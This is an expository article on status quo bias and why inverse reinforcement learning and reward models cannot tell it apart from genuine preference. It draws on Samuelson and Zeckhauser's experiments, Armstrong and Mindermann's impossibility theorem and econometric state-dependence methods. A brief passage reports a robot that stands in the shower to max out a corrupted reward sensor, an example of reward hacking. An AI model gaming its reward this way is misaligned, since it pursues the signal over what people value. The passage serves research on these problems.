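# Separating status quo bias from genuine preference in inverse reinforcement learning and reward modeling

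## What is status quo bias, and why does it matter to a system that learns from choices?

Status quo bias is the tendency to keep the current state of affairs, or accept the default option, more often than one's own values would support. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in decisions about money, insurance and jobs. It matters in machine learning because many systems infer people's preferences from their choices, and a choice to leave things alone could reflect either a genuine preference or the bias.

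A university lecturer joined her employer's pension scheme twelve years ago and split her contributions equally between a bond fund and a stock fund. She can change the split every year at no cost but never has. An AI assistant now manages her finances and has to infer her preferences from that record. She may like the equal split, she may have meant to revisit it and never got round to it, or she may have found the fund documents so tedious that she would have kept any split. The record is the same in each case, but the assistant should leave the split alone if she likes it and probably ask her about it if she doesn't.

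Her inaction is common. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, examined TIAA-CREF, the American teachers' retirement scheme, whose members also divide their premiums between bonds and stocks. According to a survey by the scheme, only 28% of members had ever changed their allocation, although they had belonged for twelve years on average and almost all knew that changing it was free. Only one in three described their first allocation as an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess.

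Members' persistence with their allocations is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. New members, who had no existing allocation, mostly chose much the same splits as long-standing members of their own age. When both groups choose alike, we can't tell inertia from an unchanged preference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser say that persistence is not in itself evidence of bias, and they turned to experiments to investigate further.

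### What the experiments found

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Each question had a neutral version, in which every option was new, and several status quo versions, in which one of the options was already in place. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In a status quo version, the student inherits a portfolio with a good deal already invested in the moderate-risk company, and is told that the tax and brokerage consequences of a change are insignificant. No student saw two versions of the same question, so any difference between versions had to come from the framing or from chance.

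For 46 of the 66 options tested, students chose the option most often when it was the status quo, less often on neutral terms, and least often when some other option was the status quo. There were exceptions. In a two-way choice between a tan and a white car, students picked tan less often when it was the current colour (40%) than on neutral terms (56%). Pooling all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines:

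$$S = 0.17 + 0.83\,N \qquad\qquad A = 0.83\,N$$

Here *N* is the share of people who choose an option on neutral terms, *S* is the share who choose it when it is the status quo, and *A* is the share who choose it when another option is the status quo. If two options are equally popular on neutral terms, about 59% of people choose the one that is the status quo and 41% choose the other. With four equally popular options, the status quo gets 38.5% and each of the others gets 20.5%. The less popular an option is on neutral terms, the more it gains from being the status quo.

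The same equations would describe a group in which 17 people in 100 always keep what they have and the other 83 choose as if no option were the status quo. The data don't show that people divide this way, but they might, so it is risky to apply the average to one person. The lecturer might always keep the current option or have no status quo bias at all.

The gap between *S* and *N* is the status quo effect, the extra chance an option has of being chosen because it is the current or default one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser call this whole gap a bias. It is safer to reserve "bias" for the part of the gap that is a mistake by the chooser's own values, because the experiments measure the gap but not how much of it is a mistake.

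One question measured the effect in rent. Some students said what rent increase they would accept to move their firm from an older office building to a better-placed newer one, and others said what reduction they would need to move the other way. In both cases, the new landlord would pay all moving costs. On a common base, those in the older building would accept an average increase of 10.1% to move, while those in the newer building would need an average reduction of 22.4%. People without status quo bias would have given nearly the same figure in both directions.

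The evidence was more mixed when students had chosen the status quo themselves, as the lecturer had. In a task about leasing aircraft over two years, students showed a statistically significant bias toward their first year's decision in only two of four versions. In the cleanest version, 87% chose a large fleet when the good forecast came in the first year, compared with 66% when it came in the second year, after a bad one.

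Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger in real decisions than in these unpaid classroom exercises, because a questionnaire lacks habit, public commitment and pressure from colleagues, although people might also take more care when the stakes are real. Their field data on Harvard's health plans give this expectation some support. Only about 3% of employees switched plan in a typical year. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of long-standing members were with the incumbent insurer, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, against 22.7% of recent joiners. Unlike the pension data, this comparison shows a difference between old and new members, but it doesn't prove that staying was a mistake, because a long-standing member may have a doctor she would lose by moving, and a new member may not.

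### How well the findings have held up

In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the original questions with American participants recruited online, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. They registered the design and analysis in advance. They also calculated that the original experiment had been too small, with an average 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

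Xiao and colleagues replicated the effect in three of the four questions. It was strongest in the question about dividing a public budget between car safety and highway safety. It also appeared in the choices of academic job and of investment, though many of the option-by-option comparisons in those two were not statistically significant. In the fourth question, about the colour of a new car, they found little or no effect. They suggest this may be because changing the colour costs nothing and carries no uncertainty, because the dealer had imposed the current colour only two days before, or because most people know which colours they like. They did not test these explanations, and they advise caution about the claim that the bias is pervasive. Their experiments, too, used options described as current, not options participants had actually chosen earlier.

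A chatbot version gave weaker results. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, recruited 756 people and had a chatbot ask them the budget, investment and job questions, with two options each, after either an easy or a demanding task. In the budget question after the easy task, 39% chose a 60–40 division when it was the status quo, compared with 10% when an equal division was the status quo. After the demanding task, the figures were 54% and 17%. Neither the investment nor the job question showed a significant effect after either task. (The abstract reports that two of the three questions were in line with earlier work after the easy task, but only the budget question reached significance.) With about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, so it is stronger evidence against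 a large, uniform effect than against a small one.

The status quo effect therefore seems real, and its size depends heavily on the decision. A system that subtracted 17 points from every current option would overcorrect for car colours and quite possibly undercorrect for budgets.

### Why people stay

Several causes could produce the effect, and more than one may be at work in a single decision.

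- Switching can cost money, time or relationships. Someone who stays because a move would cost more than it brought is making no error.
- People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. If the current option is the point of comparison, the drawbacks of every alternative count for more than its advantages.
- A person may not notice that there is anything to decide. Samuelson and Zeckhauser always spelled out the alternatives, which daily life often fails to do.
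- Comparing options takes effort. It can be sensible to do the analysis once and keep the result until circumstances change, and a person who never did the analysis may stay put to avoid starting.
- People come to like what they meet often. Xiao and colleagues trace this mere-exposure effect to the psychologist Robert Zajonc's work of 1968, and the current option is usually the one a person has met most.
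- A bad result tends to cause more regret after an action than after doing nothing, so staying put protects against blame, including one's own.

The experiments narrow this list only a little. Samuelson and Zeckhauser used the wording or context of their questions to rule out switching costs. They also found the effect in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, so they concluded that loss aversion could not be the only cause. Of their budget and car colour examples, only the budget result has replicated.

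Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that a respondent to the budget question who knows nothing about highway safety might keep the current division of funds on the assumption that the commission had reasons for it. The best-replicated effect therefore comes from a question where keeping the status quo may be a reasonable inference from someone else's judgement, so it would be rash to treat the whole effect as error.

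Asking people may not reveal whether status quo bias affected their choices either. In discussions afterwards, most students accepted that the pattern existed but seemed unaware that they might show it themselves.

### The current and the familiar

A tendency to choose the current option is easy to confuse with a tendency to choose a familiar one, because the current option is usually also the familiar one. But if a firm enrols a new employee in a fund she has never heard of, her current fund is unfamiliar. If she could switch back to the fund from her last job, that option would be familiar but not current. A tendency to choose familiar options is a familiarity bias when it is a mistake by the person's own values.

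Some classic examples of status quo bias are really about familiarity. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners suggested scores of layouts for the new site, and the townspeople picked one extraordinarily like the winding plan of the old town. They couldn't choose the status quo, because staying was impossible, so they chose the option that most resembled it.

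The Harvard health plan data show the same split. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper plan with higher deductibles, 466 of its members, about 5% of everyone enrolled at Harvard, switched to it within a year. Very few moved to the rival organisations. The 466 readily gave up their old plan but stayed with an insurer they knew.

Removing the familiar label does not necessarily reveal a truer preference. In blind tastings before New Coke launched in the 1980s, drinkers preferred the new recipe by a large margin, but in shops, with the labels on, the old one outsold it by three to one. One could call the shoppers biased, or say that they cared about the old drink's history, which a blind tasting leaves out.

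The difference matters to a learning system because a correction that accounts only for defaults will miss people's tendency to choose the familiar option when there is no default, such as when they compare two pieces of text.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much a person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and a machine searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

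*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) treats this as inverting a model of how people plan. The learner begins with a range of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each. It also needs a planner, which maps a person's reward function to their behaviour, including their errors and biases. For each candidate, the planner gives the probability of the actions the person took. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the candidates that made those actions likely.

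Everything depends on the planner, and the usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. Better options are chosen more often, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha\,EU(s,a')}}$$

*EU(s,a)* is the expected value of taking action *a* in state *s*, including the action's own reward and the rewards likely to follow. *α* sets how noisy the person's choices are. When *α* is zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always picking the best option.

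The noisy-rational formula assumes that people err only at random, so over many choices they still pick the better option most often. Evans and colleagues point out that human errors are more systematic. Their example is a person who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

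A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs. For language models, a developer usually shows people two answers to the same request and records which one they prefer. The developer trains the reward model to give each answer a score that fits those choices, then uses the scores to train another model, typically the one that writes the answers.

The standard link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

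$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores *r* to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of verdicts go to the higher-scoring answer. This is the noisy-rational formula for a choice between two options, with *α* set to 1, and it makes the same assumption about error.

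### How a steady lean gets into the reward

Suppose that a person values staying at *u*(stay) and switching at *u*(switch), and that some further push *b* raises the chance of staying without being part of what they value. They then stay with probability

$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(\text{stay}) + b - u(\text{switch}))}}$$

A learner that assumes plain noisy rationality has no place for *b*. It looks for the difference in reward that reproduces the choices, and finds

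$$r(\text{stay}) - r(\text{switch}) = u(\text{stay}) - u(\text{switch}) + b$$

More data make the estimate of the sum more precise but do not separate *b* from the rest of it. If people would value two options equally on neutral terms, the 59–41 split from the experiments becomes a reward advantage of about 0.36 for whichever option is current.

The original job question shows how large this effect can be. Students chose between a job at a very prestigious East Coast college with a fair chance of tenure and a job at a less prestigious West Coast college with a good chance of tenure. The last column gives the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry formula would assign to each set of answers.

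| Version of the question | Chose East Coast | Chose West Coast | Learned reward, East minus West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither job is current | 23 | 8 | +1.06 |
| East Coast job is current | 16 | 4 | +1.39 |
| West Coast job is current | 8 | 30 | −1.32 |

The jobs are the same in every row. A system trained on the last row would infer that people prefer the West Coast post, and by a wider margin than the neutral answers favour the East Coast one. A status quo effect of any size would distort what the system infers, but the size of this reversal deserves little trust because the groups were small and made up of different students, and Pilli and Nallur found no significant effect in this question.

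Repeated choices make the problem worse. Suppose the assistant sets *α* to 1 and compares the hypothesis that the lecturer values her current split one unit more than the alternative with the hypothesis that she values it one unit less. Each year without a change multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by *e*, or about 2.7, so after twelve years the odds have grown by a factor of more than 160,000. If she never opened the letters, she would have stayed under either hypothesis, and the twelve years provide no information about which split she values more.

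How the learner accounts for status quo bias depends on what the reward function can represent. If its inputs include whether an option is the current one, the learner can attach the bonus to that, and the assistant will tend to leave people with their current option. If its inputs describe only the funds, the bonus goes to the equal split itself, and the assistant may then recommend that split to a new colleague who has no status quo to keep.

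Reward models have the same weakness. If the people who compare answers consistently favor familiar phrasing, a score that adds a familiarity bonus to true quality fits their choices perfectly, and a language model trained on that score is rewarded for writing familiar text. Some evidence suggests that people do favor text to which a language model already assigns high probability, a tendency called typicality bias.

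In this example, choices reveal only the sum of the difference in value and the status quo bias, *b*, so a learner can't tell from choices alone how much each contributes. If it knew *b*, it could include the bias in its planner, the model of how a person turns preferences into choices, and subtract it to recover the difference in value. An impossibility theorem extends this problem to behaviour in general.

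## Why can choices alone not tell a bias from a preference?

Subtracting the tendency to stay with the status quo makes sense only if that tendency is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can establish that it is a mistake.

They describe a person by a reward function *R*, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy, a list of what the person would do in every situation. If $\dot\pi$ is the policy the person actually follows, a pair *(p, R)* is compatible with their behaviour when

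$$p(R) = \dot\pi$$

Each compatible pair is a decomposition of the behaviour. It gives a complete account of what the person wants and how they go about getting it, and the learner has to pick the right pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as they can by giving the learner the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, and a model of how the environment responds to each action. The learner can then predict the person perfectly and has nothing left to observe, so any remaining doubt about what the person values can't come from a shortage of data.

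### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. It also shows that any planner able to produce a given policy does so from some reward function.

For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. Paired with this planner, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour. By definition, any planner that can produce the policy does so from at least one reward function. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on the reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never have produced it.

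Three different pairs of preferences and planner fit what the lecturer has done with her pension. In the first, she likes the equal split and chooses sensibly. In the second, she likes stocks but never gets round to the paperwork. In the third, she strongly dislikes the equal split and reliably picks what she likes least. All three pairs predict that she will leave the split alone next year.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. They also put it in terms of probability. A learner that uses Bayes' rule has to know how likely the behaviour would be if the person had reward function *R*:

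$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The sum runs over planners, and *P(p)* is the weight the learner gives each one before seeing any behaviour. The formula can't be evaluated without those weights, and Theorem 1 implies that they can't come from behaviour alone.

### Ambiguities that are easier to deal with

IRL researchers have long known that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and they have ways to deal with this. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is different, and the usual remedies don't work for it.

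Some ambiguities in a reward function concern only its units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an optimal agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an assistant would give the same advice whichever set it learned. They call this representational unidentifiability and include in it the constant reward function, under which every behaviour is optimal. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, so they require a learner to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

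A different ambiguity comes from watching an agent in too few settings. If a mouse turns left in a maze with cheese on the left and a cat on the right, the turn doesn't show whether the mouse likes cheese or fears cats. Rearranging the maze would help. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. They show that a learner that can choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function, up to a change of units. Their proof requires the agent to behave optimally in every experiment.

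Reward shaping is harder to spot. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out a result that goes back to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward *r* by

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,E[\Phi(s')]$$

where *s'* is the next state and *β* is the weight the person gives to rewards one step later. The new reward function pays a bonus for being in a state and charges for it, at a discount, in the action that leads there. Along any path the bonuses and charges cancel, except for the bonus at the starting point, which every course of action receives equally. Behaviour doesn't change, though the rewards for single actions may look quite different.

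The usual solution is to assume the reward for one action in each state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, for example, the analyst takes the cost of a new engine as given and infers the other rewards from it. Kang calls this a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. With that reward fixed in each state, behaviour determines the rest of the reward function if the person is noisy-rational and the learner knows *β* and how actions lead to new states.

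Each of these remedies assumes a planner, which is optimal in Amin and Singh's work and noisy-rational in Kang's. If a person makes systematic errors, observing that person in more environments helps the learner describe their behavior better, but doesn't reveal which parts of it are errors.

### Swapping the default

Changing the default is one way to add an environment, so it might separate status quo bias from preference. The following example is idealized, and studies with real people are messier.

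Someone chooses between funds A and B many times, sometimes with A as the default and sometimes with B. Let *d* be the value of A minus the value of B, apart from any effect of the default, and let *k* be the status quo effect. Both are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. The person chooses A 73% of the time when it is the default and 12% of the time when B is. Those percentages correspond to log-odds of about 1 and −2, so

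$$d + k = 1 \qquad\qquad d - k = -2$$

which gives *d* = −0.5 and *k* = 1.5. With no default, the person would choose A about 38% of the time.

When A was always the default, the choices determined only that *d* and *k* added up to 1. Now they determine both values. Reward shaping doesn't make *k* ambiguous again, because in this example it would change the advantage of A by the same amount under both defaults, and that change cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other.

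The choices still don't determine whether *k* is part of the reward or the planner. If the person dislikes giving up what they have, *k* is part of the reward. Moving from A to B would then gain them 0.5 units but lose them 1.5, so the assistant should leave them with A. If the person would be glad to have B and simply fails to act, *k* is part of the planner, and the assistant should move them to B. Both explanations predict 73%, 12% and 38%, and their predictions will stay the same however often the default is swapped.

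Both readings also imply that a person who holds neither fund is better off with B, so they differ only on people who already have A.

*k* can also be a mix of genuine preference and error. If a share *w* of it is genuine preference, staying with A is worth −0.5 + 1.5*w* more than moving to B. Staying is better when *w* is above one third, but the choices are the same for every value of *w*.

Theorem 1 allows much stranger decompositions than these. All the planners in the table below produce exactly the same choices.

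| What the planner does | Value of A minus B when A is current | Value of A minus B when B is current | Advice to someone with A | Advice to someone with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to pick the better option | +1 | −2 | Stay | Stay |
| Tends to pick the better option, with a push of 1.5 towards the current one | −0.5 | −0.5 | Move | Stay |
| Tends to pick the worse option, with a push of 1.5 towards the current one | +0.5 | +0.5 | Stay | Move |
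| Tends to pick the worse option | −1 | +2 | Move | Move |
| Produces 73% and 12% whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Either | Either |

Between them, the rows recommend every possible combination of staying and moving. (Armstrong and Mindermann state their theorem for people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but the proof works equally well for a planner that returns probabilities.)

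The choices give no grounds for rejecting the last three rows, though most people would rightly reject them at once. A learner that starts with equal confidence in two rows will still have equal confidence in them after a million observations, because each observation is equally likely under both.

The same gap makes it hard to say when a default manipulates people. Armstrong and Mindermann count a system as overriding a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that function badly. Suppose the assistant makes A the default, which raises the share of people choosing it from 38% to 73%. If *k* is an error, the assistant has steered many people into the worse fund, but if it is a preference, those who keep A are mostly getting what they want. One has to choose a decomposition before deciding whether the assistant did anything wrong.

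### How much the ignorance could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a cautious assistant cannot count on finding a course of action that does tolerably well whatever the person values. They rely on a theorem from another problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a distorted version of the true reward. In one example, which is close to the status quo problem, a learner keeps misreading something its supervisor does in a certain state as a wish to stay there, and concludes that the state is far more desirable than it is. In another, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The robot could bake cakes instead, but its observations can't rule out that the cake readings are the corrupt ones and the shower really is good.

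Their theorem concerns regret, which is how much value a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. If nothing restricts the true reward or the distortion, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst available policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another that swaps good and bad states and changes the distortion so that the agent gets the same readings in both. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

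In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting the reversed reward is −*R*, and the argument comes down to one line. Write $V_R^{\pi}$ for the total value of policy *π* under *R*. Reversing the reward reverses the sign of this total, so

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

The right-hand side is the most that any policy could lose under *R*. The two regrets on the left add up to that amount, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

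*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an example in which one of two states gives a reward and the agent doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state gives the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as "near-maximal", which is stronger than the bound they give. The bound also covers only the worst case. It guarantees that the assistant's policy would do badly under some reward function, but not that real people have reward functions like that. In practice, it shows that caution can't replace assumptions. Everitt and colleagues draw much the same lesson. After proving the theorem, they consider settings where, for instance, designers have ensured that some states give accurate readings and can bound how many others don't.

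### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Results like Theorem 1 are common in machine learning and usually cause few problems. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a learner that favors simple curves does well in practice. Occam's razor might seem to work here too, because the hypothesis that a person reliably does the opposite of what they want sounds complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but contain no sensible account of the person's mistakes:

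- The indifferent pair has a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that returns the person's policy regardless. The person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway.
- The greedy pair has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants only to do what they do, and never makes a mistake.
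- The anti-greedy pair reverses both parts of the greedy pair. The person hates everything they do and always picks the action they hate most.

The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest that any compatible pair could be. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives the person's policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the policy, because building it from the policy takes only a few more lines of code.

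There is also a sign-flipped pair for every compatible pair, including the right one. Define the negative of a planner by

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

Reversing both the planner *p* and the reward function *R* leaves the behaviour unchanged, because (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The reversal takes only a few extra symbols, so if some pair captures exactly what a person values, another pair of almost the same complexity assigns them the opposite values.

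A few extra symbols do make some difference under the usual simplicity prior, because each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight, and twenty bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. But which of the two pairs is longer depends on the programming language. Many engineers write down a loss to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. The same program, which picks the action with the lowest number, could describe a sensible person minimising losses or a perverse one minimising rewards.

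Similarly, two programs can produce the status quo effect in the example. One adds 1.5 to the value of the current option, and the other leaves the value alone and adds 1.5 inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss this case, but the two programs should be about equally long, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose between them. It does favour treating the effect the same way everywhere, because that rule is shorter than one that treats part of the effect as error in pensions and none of it as error in friendships. This is a problem because the longer rule is more believable.

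Armstrong and Mindermann sketch what happens under several other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also remain if planners can read a reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

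### What is proved and what is conjecture

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of characters to write. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if their constructions add at most a small amount to the length of a program. For such languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that the sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the original. Someone who designed a language to avoid these results would in effect be writing their own view of the person's values into it.

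They also conjecture, on qualitative grounds, that any decomposition a reasonable person would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If they are right, a learner that preferred simple pairs would favour the wrong ones.

Part of the argument is that human error is complicated. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable decomposition must include the size of each such error for each person and situation. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the person loses nothing in the indifferent and greedy pairs and loses one unit at every step in the anti-greedy pair.

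Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about error depend on who is judging. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices break a standard axiom of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition would have to settle all such disagreements, and the person's behaviour doesn't show how. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that would, without finding one.

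These arguments suggest that the right pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest way of generating the behaviour, which may itself be very complex. If people's brains contain something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might use both, and the right pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. The best answer to this is the point about missing information, because a program that also specifies every mistake has to be longer unless there is a simple way to compute the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is evidence that none exists but not proof.

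The argument also seems to prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. A physicist could describe the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. One difference is that physicists mainly want predictions, and the degenerate pairs predict human behaviour perfectly. A system that only has to imitate the lecturer can use any of them, but one that has to manage her pension needs the right reward function because it will act on it.

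Whether the conjecture is true matters little for status quo bias. Even if the right pair were among the simplest, the sign-flipped pair would be nearly as simple, and so would a pair that moved *k* from the planner to the reward function or vice versa.

### How do people manage it?

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. A colleague who had watched the lecturer leave twelve letters unopened would probably say she was putting it off. If a colleague can judge this, why can't a machine?

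Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as well. If people reach similar conclusions from behaviour that fits every conclusion, they must already share some assumptions. These assumptions must go beyond favouring simple explanations, and people can't have learned them from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Examples might be "people usually don't want to be poor" and "someone who hasn't read a letter hasn't made a decision about it". Such assumptions may be hard to write down because they seem too obvious to mention. Armstrong and Mindermann compare them to social skills, which are easy for people and very hard to program.

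The colleague cannot tell a bias from a preference just by asking her, because what she says is also behaviour, and the policy already includes her answer to every question. To treat the answer as evidence about her values, the colleague has to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind.

This reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. It also conflicts a little with the argument for the conjecture, which relies on how much people's judgements of rationality differ. Both can be true if people agree about easy cases and disagree about hard ones. Chess is an easy case, since almost nobody thinks that a player who loses wanted to lose. Status quo effects look like a harder one, much like the shoppers' loyalty to the old Coke.

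Armstrong and Mindermann regard noisy rationality as too strong an assumption and simplicity as too weak, and they hope that something modest in between will be enough for learning preferences. Evidence about how a person reached a choice might also help, though interpreting it takes assumptions of its own. In the example of the two funds, the missing assumption is small, because it is only whether more than a third of *k* is a genuine preference.

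## How can the size of the status quo effect be measured?

In the two-fund example, swapping the default was enough to measure *k*, the status quo effect. Outside experiments, defaults are rarely swapped. Most people hold an option because they chose it earlier, so people who hold fund A tend to like it. When they choose it again, an analyst has to work out how much of the repetition comes from holding A and how much from liking it.

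People may repeat a choice because making it once changed their chance of making it again, which econometricians call state dependence, or because they have stable tastes that differ from other people's, which econometricians call heterogeneity. The status quo effect is a kind of state dependence, so measuring it requires separating the two. The economist James Heckman wrote the classic analysis of this problem in 1981.

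### Why repeated choices are ambiguous

In one hypothetical group of shoppers choosing between brands A and B, tastes are stable and a shopper's last purchase doesn't affect the next one. Half of them pick A 80% of the time, and the other half pick it 20% of the time. In a second hypothetical group, the shoppers all have the same tastes but form a habit. Their first purchase is equally likely to be A or B, and after that they repeat their last brand 68% of the time.

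Over two purchases, the two kinds of shopper produce exactly the same data. In both cases 34% buy A twice, 34% buy B twice and 32% switch. A third purchase would tell them apart:

| Earlier purchases | Chance of A next, stable tastes | Chance of A next, habit |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 76% | 68% |
| B, then A | 50% | 68% |

If a shopper's tastes are stable, only the number of times they bought each brand helps predict their next purchase, and the order doesn't matter. If they buy out of habit, their latest purchase matters most.

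This test assumes that tastes stay fixed. A shopper whose tastes change with the seasons, and who buys A all winter and B all summer, would also produce runs of the same brand, and the latest purchase would again be the best predictor of the next. The test also requires people who switch. The lecturer has never changed her pension split, so her choices are all the same and their order can't be tested.

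Keane (1997), in *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior*, explains that ignoring differences in taste makes stable preferences look like state dependence, an error economists call spurious state dependence. Ignoring state dependence makes people's tastes look more different than they are, and Keane thinks researchers notice this mistake less often. An assistant makes this second mistake when it fits a separate reward function to each client and leaves out which option the client already had. Keane also warns that no nonparametric method can separate the two explanations, so the analyst has to make assumptions about the form of tastes and habits.

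### Newcomers and forced choices

One way to measure the effect is to compare people who have a status quo with people who don't. Suppose a firm offers health plans A and B at the same premium and makes all its employees choose, with no default. Half choose A. The next year, A costs $1,000 more, and employees who do nothing keep their plan. New employees still have to choose, and 12% of them pick A, while 37% of existing employees are in A.

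If new and existing employees have the same mix of tastes, the gap of 25 percentage points is due to existing employees having a status quo. People in A liked A to begin with, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because it covers all existing employees, including those in B.

Expressing the effect in dollars requires more assumptions. A $1,000 price rise lowered the log-odds of choosing A from 0 in the first year to about −2 among newcomers. Suppose everyone is equally sensitive to price, and all other influences on a person's choice are independent from year to year. Then a *k* of 3 accounts for the gap, because it implies that 73% of people in A stay there and fewer than 1% of people in B switch to A. Since $1,000 corresponds to 2 units of log-odds, a *k* of 3 corresponds to $1,500 a year. If tastes persist, some people stayed in A because they like it, and the $1,500 estimate is wrong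 even though the 25-point gap is right.

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that made a major change to its health insurance and required its employees to enrol again. This let him compare choices made without a default with later ones, and he found substantial inertia. His choice model also estimates each person's health risk and attitude to risk. Someone who expects large medical bills has a good reason to stay in a generous plan, and a researcher who left out health risk could mistake that decision for inertia.

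Forcing people to choose removes two effects of a default at once. People have to respond, so they can't keep the default through inattention, and staying takes as much work as leaving. The difference between forced and unforced choices therefore measures the combined effect of inattention and the effort of switching, and separating the two requires further evidence. An employee who is forced to choose may still pick the plan most like the old one because it is familiar, and a researcher using this design would mistake that for genuine preference.

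Newcomers pose a different problem because they may differ from the people they are compared with. In the Harvard health plan data, for example, long-standing members may have had doctors they didn't want to lose.

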